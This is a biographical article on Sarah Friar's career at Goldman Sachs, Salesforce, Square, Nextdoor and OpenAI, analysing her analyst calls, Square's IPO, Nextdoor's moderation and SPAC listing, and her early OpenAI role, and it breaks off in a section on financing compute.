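# Sarah Friar: career from Goldman Sachs and Square to Nextdoor and OpenAI

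## How did Sarah Friar get from an engineering degree to a senior finance job in Silicon Valley?

Sarah Friar (born 24 December 1972) is a business executive from Northern Ireland. Since June 2024 she has been chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs from 2000 to 2011 and at the software company Salesforce from 2011 to 2012. She was then chief financial officer of the payments company Square until 2018, and chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, until 2024.

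A chief financial officer (CFO) raises a company's money, plans its spending and reports its results to investors. Friar spent much of her time at Goldman as an equity research analyst. An equity research analyst works for a bank, studies listed companies and advises investors whether to buy or sell their shares, usually by giving a rating ("buy", "neutral" or "sell") and a target price.

Three more terms matter for her later jobs. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, which then trade on a stock exchange. Before that, a company has only a private valuation, the value implied by the price investors paid in its latest funding round. If they paid $50 million for 5% of the business, the private valuation is $1 billion, although nobody has offered $1 billion for the whole. Once the shares trade, the company is usually valued by its market capitalisation,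 the share price multiplied by the number of shares.

### From Sion Mills to Stanford

Friar grew up in Sion Mills, a village in County Tyrone, during the Troubles, the decades of violence over whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom. In *Meet Sarah Friar*, an interview with the Irish technology network ITLG, she recalled being "surrounded by bombings and shootings". Her mother was the district nurse and her father the personnel manager at the local mill. She credits them with teaching her to put "people first", which she called her leadership mantra in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Sarah Friar, MBA ’00* (2025). She explained it as finding the right people and giving them autonomy, encouragement and "tough love".

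She told ITLG that the Troubles ended because everyone reached a certain level of wealth and comfort, and that this is why she wants to help small businesses like those Square served. That account is partial, because the peace also took years of political negotiation.

Before university, Friar won a competitive scholarship from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and worked there for a year. She then became the first in her family to go to university, earning a Master of Engineering degree in Metallurgy, Economics and Management at Oxford.

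Friar's first experience of engineering work was at a gold mine in Ghana, and by her account it nearly ended her engineering career. "The work was fine," she said in EOE Journal's *Square’s Sarah Friar*, but she was the only white woman at the mine and found it "a very sexist environment". In The Independent's *A View from the Top with Sarah Friar*, she said the experience was amazing but that she had no female role models there. EOE Journal describes the post as a job with a mining company, while The Independent describes it as an internship with Ashanti Goldfields after she graduated.

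Friar moved into consulting with McKinsey, in London and South Africa, and in 1998 went to California for an MBA at Stanford. The dot-com boom peaked while she was there, and she remembers classmates leaving early to join start-ups. She stayed, took some engineering courses alongside the business ones, and graduated in 2000 as an Arjay Miller scholar (an honour for roughly the top tenth of the class) before joining a bank.

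### Goldman Sachs, 2000–2011

Square's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015), the document a US company files before an IPO, gives the most reliable dates for this part of her career. According to the filing, she worked at Goldman from July 2000 to April 2011 in various positions, including managing director in equity research. When Square (2012) announced her hiring, it listed corporate finance first, then mergers and acquisitions, then equity research, and finally her role as business leader for Goldman's technology research group. ITLG adds that she was lead software analyst. Some later profiles describe only ten years as a software analyst, which leaves out her work on companies' own deals, although that work is closer to a CFO's than stock-picking is.

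A female mentor had advised Friar to find a career with measurable outcomes, since that leaves less room for bias. Equity research fits that advice unusually well because anyone can compare an analyst's published ratings with how the shares later performed. Friar covered companies including Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and the security-software company Symantec, now called Gen Digital.

Microsoft was the most prominent company Friar covered. She took it over in 2007 from Rick Sherlund, until then the best-known Microsoft analyst. That October, Goldman put Microsoft on its "Conviction Buy" list of strongest recommendations, with the shares at $30.42 and a target of $37 (McIntyre and Ogg, 2007, *Microsoft Earnings*). Friar expected a good quarter, helped by the video game Halo 3, new versions of Office and Windows Server, and favourable exchange rates, and she thought investors were far too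 gloomy.

The long-run result was poor, and the financial crisis explains only part of it. According to Microsoft's *Financial Review* (2012), an investor who bought Microsoft shares in June 2007 had lost 17% by June 2010, including dividends. Over the same period, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 27%, but the Nasdaq index of computer companies gained 3%. These figures start a few months before her note and run well past the quarter she was writing about, so they are only a rough test of it.

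In her second big Microsoft call, in early October 2010, she cut the rating from buy to neutral and the target from $32 to $28, and the shares fell 2% to $23.83. She said businesses were replacing their PCs more slowly than investors had hoped, and Microsoft was too weak in smartphones and tablets, where Apple and Google were already established. Most of Wall Street disagreed with her, with 30 of 39 analysts still rating the stock a buy or strong buy, according to The Royal Gazette's *Microsoft falls after Goldman downgrade* (2010).

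The same note advised Microsoft's management on how to use the company's money, which is also part of a finance executive's job. Friar wanted a larger dividend, partly because paying out more cash would keep the company careful about spending. She also suggested separating the consumer businesses. She argued that having "a foot in both camps", as quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Goldman Sachs*, kept Microsoft from following one strategy successfully, as Oracle did with business customers and Apple with consumers.

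Friar's downgrade of Microsoft to "Neutral" seems about right for the year from June 2010 to June 2011, when the stock returned about 16%, against 31% for the S&P 500 and 36% for the computer index. The downgrade looked badly timed at first, because the shares reached $28.87 before the end of December, based on Microsoft's quarterly price ranges, and an investor who sold on her note missed a gain of up to 21%. But the price was back to $23.65 at one point between April and June 2011, and it did not pass $30 until early 2012.

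Her rating of Microsoft has held up better than her reasoning. She thought the company would stay under pressure until it had a firmer foothold in phones and tablets. Goldman later became even more negative, but in December 2015, long after Friar had left, it withdrew a "sell" rating and conceded that it had underestimated Microsoft. Redmondmag's *The Schwartz Report* (2015) attributed the recovery to Office 365, the Azure cloud service, Windows 10 and acquisitions, and did not list phones.

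### Her record on Salesforce

Friar covered Salesforce before she joined it, and for a time she was its most negative analyst. Salesforce sells businesses subscriptions to online software for managing customers. Goldman's "sell" rating began with her colleague Sasa Zorovic, who downgraded the shares in January 2008, according to Barrett (2008) in *Is the Price Right for Salesforce.com?*. By April 2009 Goldman had a target price of just $23, according to Notablecalls (2009) in *(NYSE:CRM): SMB survey highlights renewal pricing pressure; reiterate CL Sell*. Goldman based its argument on a survey in which 48% of small and medium-sized customers said they would soon negotiate their contracts down. Notablecalls did not name the analyst, so it is unclear whether this was Friar's work.

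By the autumn, though, the rating was certainly hers, and she was the only one of 32 analysts with a "sell". She gave it up on 9 November 2009. As Barrett (2009), in *Adobe, Salesforce Jump on Goldman Upgrades*, reported, she moved to neutral with a target of $61, exactly the previous Friday's closing price. She now granted Salesforce a "dominant position" in its field but still thought the shares very expensive. They rose 4% that day, to $63.42. (She also upgraded Adobe to buy, with a target of $42 against a price of $36.58.)

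The "sell" recommendation had been a costly mistake for anyone who followed it. Salesforce's annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to January 2012 shows that an investment in the company grew about 2.4-fold between January 2009 and January 2010.

Six months after the first upgrade, she raised her rating on Salesforce to buy, according to a news report that a blogger later reposted as *Salesforce.com* (2012). She set a target of $102 when the shares were at $86.16. She wrote that changes in the company and its market over the previous 12 months had changed her mind, and she raised her forecasts for three successive years' profits. Investors who had waited for her buy rating had missed a rise of more than a third since November, but the shares went on to pass $102 between August and October 2010 and closed as high as $150.58 in the following quarter.

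TipRanks' *Sarah Friar Profile*, a page on a website that scores analysts, dates the buy rating to 4 May 2010 and credits it with a gain of 52% over the next year, her best call on the site. Her overall score there is bad, with four of eight scored ratings making money and an average return of −19.4%. TipRanks lists two Salesforce ratings with an average return of −43.75%, so if one gained 52%, the other must have lost about 139%. A rating can lose more than 100% only if it is a "sell" and the share price more than doubles. A second "sell", on another company, lost 99.5%. Without those two, the other six ratings average a gain of roughly 14%.

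Eight ratings are far too few to judge an analyst by, and according to the site, its data may be incomplete. Still, the pattern is consistent with the filings. Friar's worst published call was to doubt a fast-growing software company because its shares looked expensive. She publicly changed her mind late, but before much of the rise in the share price.

### Leaving the bank for Salesforce

Friar has given two compatible accounts of why she left Goldman. She stressed to ITLG the influence of a mentor who told her every time they met that she would be a great operator, someone who runs part of a company rather than advising it from outside. This made her question her choice of career and gave her the confidence to change it.

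A profile by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners adds two details. One day she came home wanting to open champagne because a woman on her team had been promoted. Her husband pointed out that she never got so excited about stocks and asked whether she was in the right job. She had also just learned that Goldman had passed her over for partner, the bank's most senior rank. The mentor's advice may have been the deeper cause, but the missed partnership helps to explain the timing.

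Sources disagree slightly on when Friar left Goldman. Square says she left and joined Salesforce in April 2011. According to *Goldman Sachs hires Heather Bellini as new software analyst* (2011), she left in January and started at Salesforce in April. Her last rating on TipRanks is from 12 January 2011, so she probably stopped publishing then and stayed formally employed until the spring. She joined Salesforce about eleven months after telling investors to buy its shares. Her replacement, Heather Bellini, had recommended Salesforce while at UBS in January 2008, the same day Goldman first rated it "sell".

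Friar was senior vice president of finance and strategy at Salesforce, not its CFO. Graham Smith was CFO from March 2008 and still held the post when the company filed its annual report in early 2012. Friar was not among the seven executive officers listed in that filing.

When Friar joined Salesforce, its costs were growing faster than its revenue. In the year to January 2012, revenue rose 37%, from $1.66 billion to $2.27 billion, but a profit of $64 million turned into a loss of $12 million. Salesforce also bought several businesses that year. The largest purchase, for about $337 million, was Radian6, which tracked what people wrote about companies on social media. Finance and strategy staff would normally work on such purchases, but there is no public record of which decisions were Friar's, and she was there for only the last ten months of that financial year.

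The job gave her experience inside a software company's finance department, which neither McKinsey nor Goldman could offer. She stayed for 15 months. In June 2012 Square announced that it had hired her as CFO, and she started in July.

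## What did she do as Square's chief financial officer?

When Friar arrived in July 2012, Square was a three-year-old company with one main product, a small card reader that plugged into a phone. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had started it with Jim McKelvey, an artist who had lost business because he could not take card payments. A market trader could sign up in minutes, and Square took a percentage of each sale. According to The Next Web's *Square now processes $6b in payments annually, employs over 300 people* (2012), over a million individuals and businesses used it to take payments at a rate of more than $6 billion a year. Square had grown from 80 staff to over 300 in a year and had never had a CFO.

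Based on figures in its *Form S-1*, Square charged $2.98 on an average $100 sale in 2014 and paid out about $1.90 of that in fees, mostly to the banks that issue cards. The remaining $1.08 had to cover staff, fraud, marketing and new products. Because so much of its revenue went to fees, Square also reported "adjusted revenue", which leaves out those fees and a contract with the coffee chain Starbucks.

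Square lost about $25 million on its Starbucks contract in 2013 and $28 million in 2014. The companies signed it in August 2012, weeks after Friar started, so she probably inherited most of the terms. In August 2015 Square let Starbucks begin moving to another processor in return for higher rates, and Square (2016) reported that the contract was breaking even by the last quarter of 2015.

### A job that grew beyond finance

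Square added several businesses while Friar was there. In 2013 it launched Square Cash, later renamed Cash App, which let individuals send each other money. In May 2014 it launched Square Capital, which advanced cash to sellers and took repayment as a share of their card sales. Outside investors supplied most of the money, so Square could advance more while taking on less of the risk.

In June 2015 Dorsey also began running Twitter, and Fortune (2015) immediately asked how many extra roles Friar and another senior executive would have to fill. The extent of her role became clearest three years later, when she resigned and Dorsey had to reassign her duties. According to The Fly, he moved payroll, customer success and a platform engineering group to the unit serving sellers, and gave corporate development to the legal team until a new CFO arrived. CFOs often oversee corporate development, which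 covers acquisitions and partnerships, but they don't usually oversee engineering or customer support. Restaurant Dive described her as a lead architect of Square's strategy for restaurants.

### The November 2015 IPO

Square published its prospectus on 14 October 2015. Revenue had risen 54% in 2014 to $850 million, but the net loss had grown from $104 million to $154 million. In the first half of 2015, revenue rose 51% and the loss narrowed slightly from a year earlier, to $77.6 million. But in the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to 46% and the loss rose to $53.9 million from about $38 million.

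Square first proposed a price of $11 to $13 a share but settled for $9 on 18 November. Square sold 25.65 million shares and a charitable fund created by Dorsey sold another 1.35 million, raising $243 million in total. The banks, led by Friar's old employer Goldman Sachs, then used their option to buy 4.05 million more. After fees and expenses, Square received $245.7 million.

Primack (2015) calculated in *Term Sheet* that the company's market capitalisation at $9 a share was about $2.9 billion, less than half the $6 billion private valuation from its last funding round. The price per share was down 42% from the $15.46 those investors had paid. Comparing the valuations exaggerates the fall because they imply different share counts, 388 million for the private figure and 322 million for the public one. The private figure probably included shares that staff had options to buy.

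Square's IPO can look like a failed sale. Fortune blamed the company's growing losses, its slowing revenue and concern about Dorsey's two jobs. *Square IPO Summary* (2015), by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described investors' main dispute as whether to value Square as a payments company, which would mean a lower price, or as a software company.

But it was a poor time to sell shares in a technology start-up. Box and Pure Storage, the other two start-ups valued privately at more than $1 billion that went public that year, had disappointed too. Match Group, the profitable owner of Tinder, had to accept the bottom of its price range in the same week. Primack thought Square was right to take the low price, because companies that postpone an IPO often never hold one.

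The first day of trading partly supported this more generous view. The shares closed at $13.07, up 45%, so Square could have raised about $121 million more by selling at that price. But $13.07 was still 15% below what the last private investors had paid, so the bankers' caution explains only part of the gap. Friar also shared the pricing decision with Dorsey, the banks and a board that included the investor Vinod Khosla and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

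### Who paid for the low price

The low price triggered a ratchet, a promise of extra shares to earlier investors if the IPO price falls below an agreed level. In 2014 Square had sold 9.7 million "Series E" shares at $15.46 each, and it had promised the buyers a 20% gain at the IPO. Each of their shares therefore had to turn into $18.56 worth of ordinary stock:

- At $9, $18.56 buys 2.06 ordinary shares, so 9.7 million Series E shares became 20 million.
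- That is 10.3 million more than the investors would otherwise have received, worth about $93 million at the IPO price.
- About $63 million of this made up for the fall from $15.46 to $9, and the other $30 million was the promised profit.

Square's 2016 annual report gives the number of extra shares as 10,299,696, within ten of the formula's result. It also records an accounting charge of only $32.2 million, because the accountants compared the value of all the shares these investors received with the money they had put in.

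Square paid no cash, but the combined stake of the other shareholders, including founders, staff and earlier investors, shrank by about 3% of the company. The investors who had paid $11.01 a share in September 2012, two months after Friar joined, had no such protection, and their shares were briefly worth less than they had paid. Even within Series E, the buyers of the last 1.9 million shares, which Square sold in 2015, got nothing extra. People who bought in the IPO, by contrast, could allow for the ratchet in the price they offered, because Square had disclosed it beforehand.

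The ratchet also gave Square a reason to hold out for a higher price. At $12, the middle of the proposed range, it would have had to issue only 5.3 million extra shares. Square accepted $9 anyway, which suggests that the banks had found little demand at higher prices.

### Growth after the IPO

Square kept growing quickly, and its losses eventually shrank. The figures below come from the prospectus and from Square's annual report for 2017.

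| Year | Card payments ($bn) | Total revenue ($m) | Adjusted revenue ($m) | Net loss ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 6.5 | 203 | 68 | 85 |
| 2013 | 14.8 | 552 | 160 | 104 |
| 2014 | 23.8 | 850 | 276 | 154 |
| 2015 | 35.6 | 1,267 | 452 | 180 |
| 2016 | 49.7 | 1,709 | 687 | 172 |
| 2017 | 65.3 | 2,214 | 984 | 63 |

Square processed $84.7 billion in card payments in 2018, according to that year's annual report. Its adjusted revenue was about $1.59 billion, according to an investor's tally in the forum post *Thoughts on Square's Q4*. Square was still losing money when Friar left in December, and it lost $28.2 million in the final quarter.

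Square did much better than its own forecasts, which are a central part of a CFO's job. In March 2016, it told investors to expect adjusted revenue of $600–620 million for the year and $6–12 million of "adjusted EBITDA", a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. It delivered $687 million and $45 million. The second figure makes Square look more profitable than it was, because it excludes share-based pay, which cost $139 million that year. Cautious forecasts are also easier to beat. But investors like companies that keep beating expectations, and by February 2019 Square had done so for nine quarters in a row, according to AlphaStreet. This probably explains much of Friar's reputation on Wall Street.

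### Did she add $30 billion?

Friar's official biographies say that she added $30 billion to Square's market value. That figure is about right only if the increase is measured on the right day. Square had 396 million shares in February 2018 and 420 million a year later, so about 411 million is a reasonable estimate for October 2018. On 9 October, the day before she resigned, the shares closed at about $86, which made the company worth roughly $35 billion, or $32 billion more than at the IPO. The increase fell to $29 billion the next day and to just over $25 billion the day after.

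Nearly $8 billion of the increase was not a gain for existing shareholders. It came from the almost 90 million shares Square had issued since the IPO, many of them to staff exercising options.

Square's growth does not by itself show how much credit Friar deserves. Between 2015 and 2018, adjusted revenue grew about 3.5-fold while the company's market value grew about 12-fold, so investors were paying about 3.5 times as much for each dollar of revenue. Much of the rise in market value came late. Even after her resignation pushed the shares down, they were up 127% over 12 months, according to Fox Business' *Why Square Inc. Stock Was Slammed Thursday*.

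Dorsey, the product teams and the stock market all contributed to the growth. But a CFO can also make a difference, because investors' willingness to pay more depends partly on whether they trust a company's numbers. Thomas McCrohan of the bank Mizuho called Friar "the key instrumental force" behind Square's credibility with investors. It is fair to say that she "helped to add" the $30 billion, though the figure can't show how much of it was due to her.

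### Her resignation

On 10 October 2018 Square announced that Friar would leave to become chief executive of Nextdoor. Its shares closed that day at $77.45, down 10%. Sonenshine (2018) wrote in *Square Shares Plunge as CFO Leaves* that the fall had nothing to do with the wider sell-off in technology stocks.

The timing suggests otherwise. Business Insider India's *Square's CFO is leaving to be CEO of Nextdoor* (2018) is timestamped the equivalent of 4:35 pm in New York, 35 minutes after the market closed, and PYMNTS described a fall in Square's shares of more than 8% on top of the 10% loss in regular trading. *Square's Longtime CFO Said She's Leaving for a CEO Job* (Dobush, 2018) reported that the Dow Jones lost about 3.2% that day and only 17 companies in the S&P 500 rose.

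On Thursday, 11 October, the first full day of trading after the news, Square's shares fell by as much as 16% and closed at $69.03, down 11%, which cut the company's value by about $3.5 billion. Some of that drop may again have been due to a fall in the wider market. The shares regained 7.2% on Friday, according to *Allow yourself to fail in public* (2018), a news story reposted on a blog. That left them roughly 4–5% below their price before the announcement.

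Analysts described her departure as a serious loss. BNN Bloomberg's *Square analysts expect CFO's exit to make stock slump even worse* (2018) summarised them as saying that Friar "essentially ran the business", which freed Dorsey to lead two companies. Peter Christiansen of Citi came closest to saying this, but he described it as a perception, "whether it's true or not". He called her a key architect of Square's business model, but also noted that Square had rarely put its other leaders in front of investors, which would make any CFO look more dominant than she was. None of the five analysts quoted changed their rating on the shares, and only McCrohan cut his target price, from $95 to $90.

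Dorsey described Friar's role differently to staff and investors. He told staff that she was "a multidimensional leader who considered our entire business", and that he had always thought they would run Square together. On the next earnings call, when he had to reassure investors, he said that the heads of Cash App, Caviar (a food-delivery service), the seller business and other units "operate and make all the decisions around their business" (AllMind, *XYZ Q3 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018).

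Square had experienced people in charge of its main products as early as 2015, and the duties Dorsey reassigned when Friar left did not include running Cash App or the seller business. But Dorsey also said that having those people in place left "me and our CFO" free to decide how much to invest in each unit.

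## How did Nextdoor fare while she was chief executive?

Friar became chief executive of Nextdoor in December 2018, her first time running a company. Users sign up for Nextdoor with their real names and addresses and see posts from people who live nearby. They use it to find a plumber, sell a sofa or warn each other about burglaries. Local businesses and public agencies also post there.

According to Nextdoor's annual report for 2023, the service opened in 2011, began carrying ads in 2016 and earns almost all its revenue from them. Most ads compete in an auction based on how likely a user is to respond and how much a response is worth to the advertiser. If a roofer would pay $50 for an enquiry and has a 0.1% chance of getting one each time its ad appears, each appearance is worth 5 cents. For a bakery that would pay $5 and has a 2% chance, each appearance is worth 10 cents, so the bakery's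 ad wins. Nextdoor can also aim ads at homeowners, parents or people who have just moved. But advertisers can reach local customers through Facebook and Google too, and both are vastly larger.

Co-founder Nirav Tolia had announced in July 2018 that he would step down as chief executive, and he kept a seat on the board. For Friar, the job was a promotion from CFO, and it fitted a mentor's advice that she would be a great operator. Many of Nextdoor's advertisers were small businesses like those Square served. Her upbringing also seems to have mattered. The Sunday Times headlined a 2022 interview with her "I grew up with bombs, so I don't want to spread hate".

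### Racial profiling and hostile posts

Critics had accused some Nextdoor users of spreading hate. From 2015 journalists reported that people were posting warnings about "suspicious" strangers for little reason beyond their race. In 2016 Nextdoor began asking users who posted such warnings to include details other than race. Tolia said in February 2017 that this and similar changes had cut racial profiling in crime and safety posts by 75%. But that May BuzzFeed News found that profiling was still common and that Nextdoor had only partly introduced the measures it had promised. Friar inherited the problem when she became chief executive.

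The complaints continued under her. In 2019 The Root described people of colour, and one transgender person, who said Nextdoor users had posted alerts about them when they were simply walking in their own neighbourhoods.

The worst moment came in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer. Nextdoor publicly supported Black Lives Matter, but some of its volunteer moderators deleted posts that mentioned the movement, and some users who had discussed race had their accounts suspended. Many moderators used their national forum to object to the company's position. The Verge reported that Nextdoor was struggling to shed its reputation as a "snitch" app that wealthy white people used to profile neighbours and report them to the police. The congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called this its "Karen problem", using the slang for an entitled white woman to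 mean one who reports Black neighbours.

The dispute exposed a weakness in Nextdoor's moderation. In a report to California's attorney general, Nextdoor said its rules are mostly enforced by "real people who live in the local neighborhoods they moderate", with help from paid staff and software. These volunteers know the local context, but if a prejudice is common in their neighbourhood, they may share it.

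Friar responded within weeks. On 11 June Nextdoor told moderators explicitly to allow discussion of Black Lives Matter. She condemned "systemic racism" in a blog post and promised moderators more resources and support. Nextdoor then removed "forward to police", a feature that since 2016 had let users send posts directly to local police. The company said it had been reviewing the feature for several months.

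Nextdoor also relied less on volunteers for the most sensitive cases. By 2021, it sent reports of discrimination and misinformation straight to paid staff, according to its fourth-quarter shareholder letter. Most other reports went to more than 230,000 volunteers, with a median review time of 4.6 hours.

The change most closely tied to Friar's talk of kindness was the Kindness Reminder, which Nextdoor developed with social scientists. When software flags a draft post as possibly hurtful, it prompts the writer to reconsider before publishing. Nextdoor added a similar Anti-Racism Reminder and, in 2022, a Constructive Conversations Reminder. In 2023 it used generative AI to suggest more constructive wording for comments that might break the rules.

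Nextdoor reported that in 2021, 35% of users who saw the Kindness Reminder edited their post or decided not to publish it, which is the main evidence that the prompts worked. That is a good result for such a simple measure if most of the edits made the posts kinder. But some people rewrite or abandon angry posts without any prompt, so a proper test would hide the reminder from a random group of users and compare their posts with those of users who saw it. Nextdoor reported only "similar efficacy" for its variations on the reminder, including the Anti-Racism Reminder.

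Nextdoor also reported that fewer than 0.2% of accounts needed a review for harmful or hurtful content in 2021. With about 69 million members, that could mean more than 100,000 accounts, and one account can upset a whole neighbourhood. The figure also depends on posts being flagged, so it can miss what worried critics most, posts that profile people but seem fine to the neighbours.

In the same letter, Nextdoor described tools to slow people down in heated arguments and a new posting tool meant to be "simple, frictionless, and intuitive". Slowing people down was in tension with Nextdoor's commercial interests, because more posts mean more activity and therefore more ads.

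Friar removed the feature with the most obvious potential for harm and added sensible safeguards. None of the company's figures shows whether racial profiling on Nextdoor declined while she was chief executive.

### Going public through a SPAC

The pandemic made Nextdoor more useful. Shen (2021) recalled in *What to know about Nextdoor as it goes public* that people used the site to trade flour and hand sanitiser during shortages. The company reported that user engagement rose 80% in March 2020. In July 2021 it announced that it would go public.

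Nextdoor didn't hold an IPO of its own. It merged with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell company that raises cash and then merges with a private company, which thereby becomes listed. People who buy shares in a SPAC put up their money before they know which business they will own. In return, they can ask for it back once the SPAC has chosen one. For Nextdoor, the process went as follows:

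1. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures set up a shell company in January 2021. The shell sold shares to the public and held about $416 million in a trust.
2. On 6 July 2021 Nextdoor (2021) announced the merger, which valued the combined company at about $4.3 billion. Other investors, including T. Rowe Price and ARK Invest, agreed to put in $270 million at $10 a share. Friar bought some of these shares herself.
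3. Shareholders in the shell then had the chance to take their money back. Shortly before the merger, Nextdoor calculated that the trust would shrink by about 13%, to $363 million, if everyone who had asked for a refund went through with it. Many changed their minds, and $404 million was left at the end.
4. The merger closed on 5 November, and Nextdoor expected its shares to start trading on the New York Stock Exchange three days later, under the symbol "KIND".

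Nextdoor raised $674 million in all, or $629 million after costs. That was more than two and a half times what Square had received from its IPO. The $4.3 billion valuation included this new cash, so investors valued the existing business at roughly $3.6 billion. Nextdoor's private valuation had been $2.1 billion in May 2019.

Vinod Khosla, the head of Khosla Ventures, had been a director of Square when it went public, so he already knew Friar's work, which may have helped bring the deal about. Large outside investors paid the same $10 a share, so the price wasn't simply a favour from an old colleague.

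### Fast growth, then almost none

Nextdoor grew very quickly until its listing, then slowed sharply. Its revenue was about $83 million in 2019, Friar's first full year. That figure and the 2020 row below are calculated from the growth rates and loss margins in the 2021 shareholder letter. The later figures come from that letter and from Nextdoor's annual results for 2022 and for 2023 (Nextdoor, 2024).

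| Year | Revenue ($m) | Revenue growth | Net loss ($m) | Weekly active users, last quarter (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 123 | 49% | 75 | 27 |
| 2021 | 192 | 56% | 95 | 36 |
| 2022 | 213 | 11% | 138 | 40 |
| 2023 | 218 | 3% | 148 | 42 |

According to Value the Markets' *Nextdoor Stock Surges After Going Public via SPAC* (2021), Nextdoor projected growth of 47% in 2021 and 40% in 2022, with a loss of $101 million in 2021. It comfortably beat its 2021 targets. On 1 March 2022, it raised its 2022 revenue forecast slightly, to $254–256 million, but revenue fell about $42 million short. It had also expected an adjusted EBITDA loss of 18% of revenue, and the actual loss was 35%.

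Friar raised Nextdoor's forecast just before the company missed it by a wide margin. She couldn't control the advertising market, but raising the forecast was a serious misjudgement. At Square, by contrast, she had built her reputation on forecasts that the company kept beating.

Nextdoor's revenue did not keep pace with its number of users, so the company earned less from each one. Revenue per weekly user was $6.13 in 2021 and, based on the growth rates the company reported, fell to about $5.60 in 2022 and $5.30 in 2023. *Nextdoor*, a Stanford teaching case about Friar's leadership (Montgomery and Saloner, 2024), described raising this figure as her focus going into 2024.

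The user numbers look less impressive given that the old weekly count included people who only engaged with Nextdoor's emails. On that count, Nextdoor (2025) reported 46.1 million weekly users in the first quarter of 2025. It then switched to counting "platform" users, defined in StatementDog's transcript of a 2025 earnings call as those who engage directly on the app or website, and reported only 21.8 million for the second quarter. If the proportion was similar in Friar's time, around half of Nextdoor's weekly users weren't opening the app or website.

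Costs were the other problem, because Nextdoor had hired for growth that didn't come. In November 2023 it announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff to save up to $60 million a year (Nextdoor, 2023). Friar called it "the hardest decision we have had to make" and said the cuts should let the company stop using up cash by the end of 2025. CFO Mike Doyle resigned the same day, and Friar replaced him with Matt Anderson, who had worked with her at Square. Nextdoor ended 2023 with 594 employees.

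### How much of the decline was Nextdoor's own?

Shares that investors bought for $10 in 2021 had lost most of their value by early 2024. The price was $2.04 on 27 February 2024, four days after Nextdoor announced that Friar was leaving, according to GuruFocus' *Q4 2023 Nextdoor Holdings Inc Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). On 7 May, near the end of her time there, GuruFocus listed the price as $2.27, 77% below the listing price. The company's 394 million shares were worth about $800 million in February, compared with a valuation of $4.3 billion when it agreed to go public.

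Revenue rose by 14% between 2021 and 2023, so falling sales can't explain Nextdoor's lower valuation. The price investors would pay for each dollar of revenue fell from about $22 at the 2021 valuation to less than $4 in February 2024. At Square, the same ratio had risen sharply while she was there. It would be inconsistent to blame her entirely for the fall at Nextdoor without also giving her all the credit for the rise at Square.

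Much of the fall would probably have happened under any chief executive. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and investors became much less willing to pay for profits that might be years away. Most companies that had listed through SPACs in 2021 fell far below $10 a share. Nextdoor had sold its shares near the top of the market, which hurt the buyers but left the company with the money it had raised.

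The advertising slump also hit the whole industry, at least at first. Nextdoor's revenue grew by 11% in 2022, compared with 12% at Snap and 9% at Pinterest, while revenue at Meta, the owner of Facebook, fell by 1%.

Nextdoor was unusually exposed, though, because one of its main selling points to advertisers was its access to homeowners. The businesses most interested in reaching them, in financial services, home services and property, suffer when mortgages become expensive. Nextdoor attributed a 10% fall in its revenue in the last quarter of 2022 to lower spending by these advertisers.

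The advertising market is a weaker explanation for Nextdoor's slow growth in 2023. In November of that year Friar was still describing a "difficult advertising backdrop", but Meta's revenue grew by 16% over the year and Pinterest's by 9%. Nextdoor's grew by only 3%, although it was a far smaller company and should have had more room to grow. Snap's revenue did not grow at all. By then Nextdoor's main problem was probably that too few people used it often enough to make it essential for advertisers.

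### Her departure

On 23 February 2024 Nextdoor (2024) announced that Friar would step down and that Tolia would return as chief executive. Friar would stay into the second quarter to help with the handover. Nextdoor's shares jumped that day, whereas Square's had fallen when she left Square.

Two other pieces of good news in the same announcement could each have raised the share price, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean investors were glad to see her go. Revenue for the last quarter of 2023 was $56 million, above the forecast of $50–52 million. The board also approved another $150 million for share buybacks, nearly a fifth of the company's market value.

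In the announcement, Friar said only that "the time is now right" to hand the company back to Tolia. In a fuller account, she said she had done what she could, was leaving a sound balance sheet and felt she was plateauing.

The claim about the balance sheet is true. Nextdoor had $531 million in cash and investments at the end of 2023, down from $716 million two years earlier, partly because it bought back shares. Much of its reported loss was share-based pay, which uses no cash. But investors valued the whole company at $800 million, which left only about $270 million for the business itself, little more than a year's revenue.

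Friar also said that Nextdoor had "nearly tripled" since 2018, to more than 88 million verified members. That counts everyone who has confirmed an account, however rarely they return. The share who were active each week fell from 52% at the end of 2021 to about 48% two years later, even by the old, more generous measure of activity.

Tolia was blunter about the change. In Axios' *Nextdoor reboots app to power daily life* (2025), he attributed his return to the weak share price and a product whose potential was "not being realized". He had a reason to stress the problems, since he was promoting a redesigned app. He had also sat on the board while Friar was in charge.

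Nextdoor has since come close to breaking even. Nextdoor (2026) reported record revenue of $75 million and a loss of $2 million for the second quarter of 2026. However, the shares closed at $1.88 on 20 November 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Nextdoor Holdings, Inc*, below their price when Friar left.

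## What has she done and said as OpenAI's chief financial officer?

After announcing that she would leave Nextdoor, Friar thought she might retire. She recalled in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar* that OpenAI approached her within a few weeks through Larry Summers, an OpenAI director who had also sat on Square's board. OpenAI (2024) announced her appointment on 10 June 2024. Her job was to keep research funded and make sure the company could grow with its customers.

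Brad Lightcap was OpenAI's CFO before he became chief operating officer, so some profiles are wrong to call Friar the company's first. OpenAI called her simply CFO in its announcement.

Friar told The Irish Times that OpenAI needed to raise money and win investors' respect, and that it "hadn't really had a business plan". Taken literally, that is too harsh, because OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models, and by her own later figures its annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023. It probably lacked a long-range plan that tied this revenue to its spending.

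### Paying for compute years ahead

Friar's biggest problem has been paying for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. A large data centre takes years to build, and whoever finances it wants a customer to commit first. OpenAI therefore has to promise payments long before it knows how many people will use ChatGPT when the building opens. It risks having to turn customers away if it orders too little, or owing money for machines it doesn't need if it orders too much.

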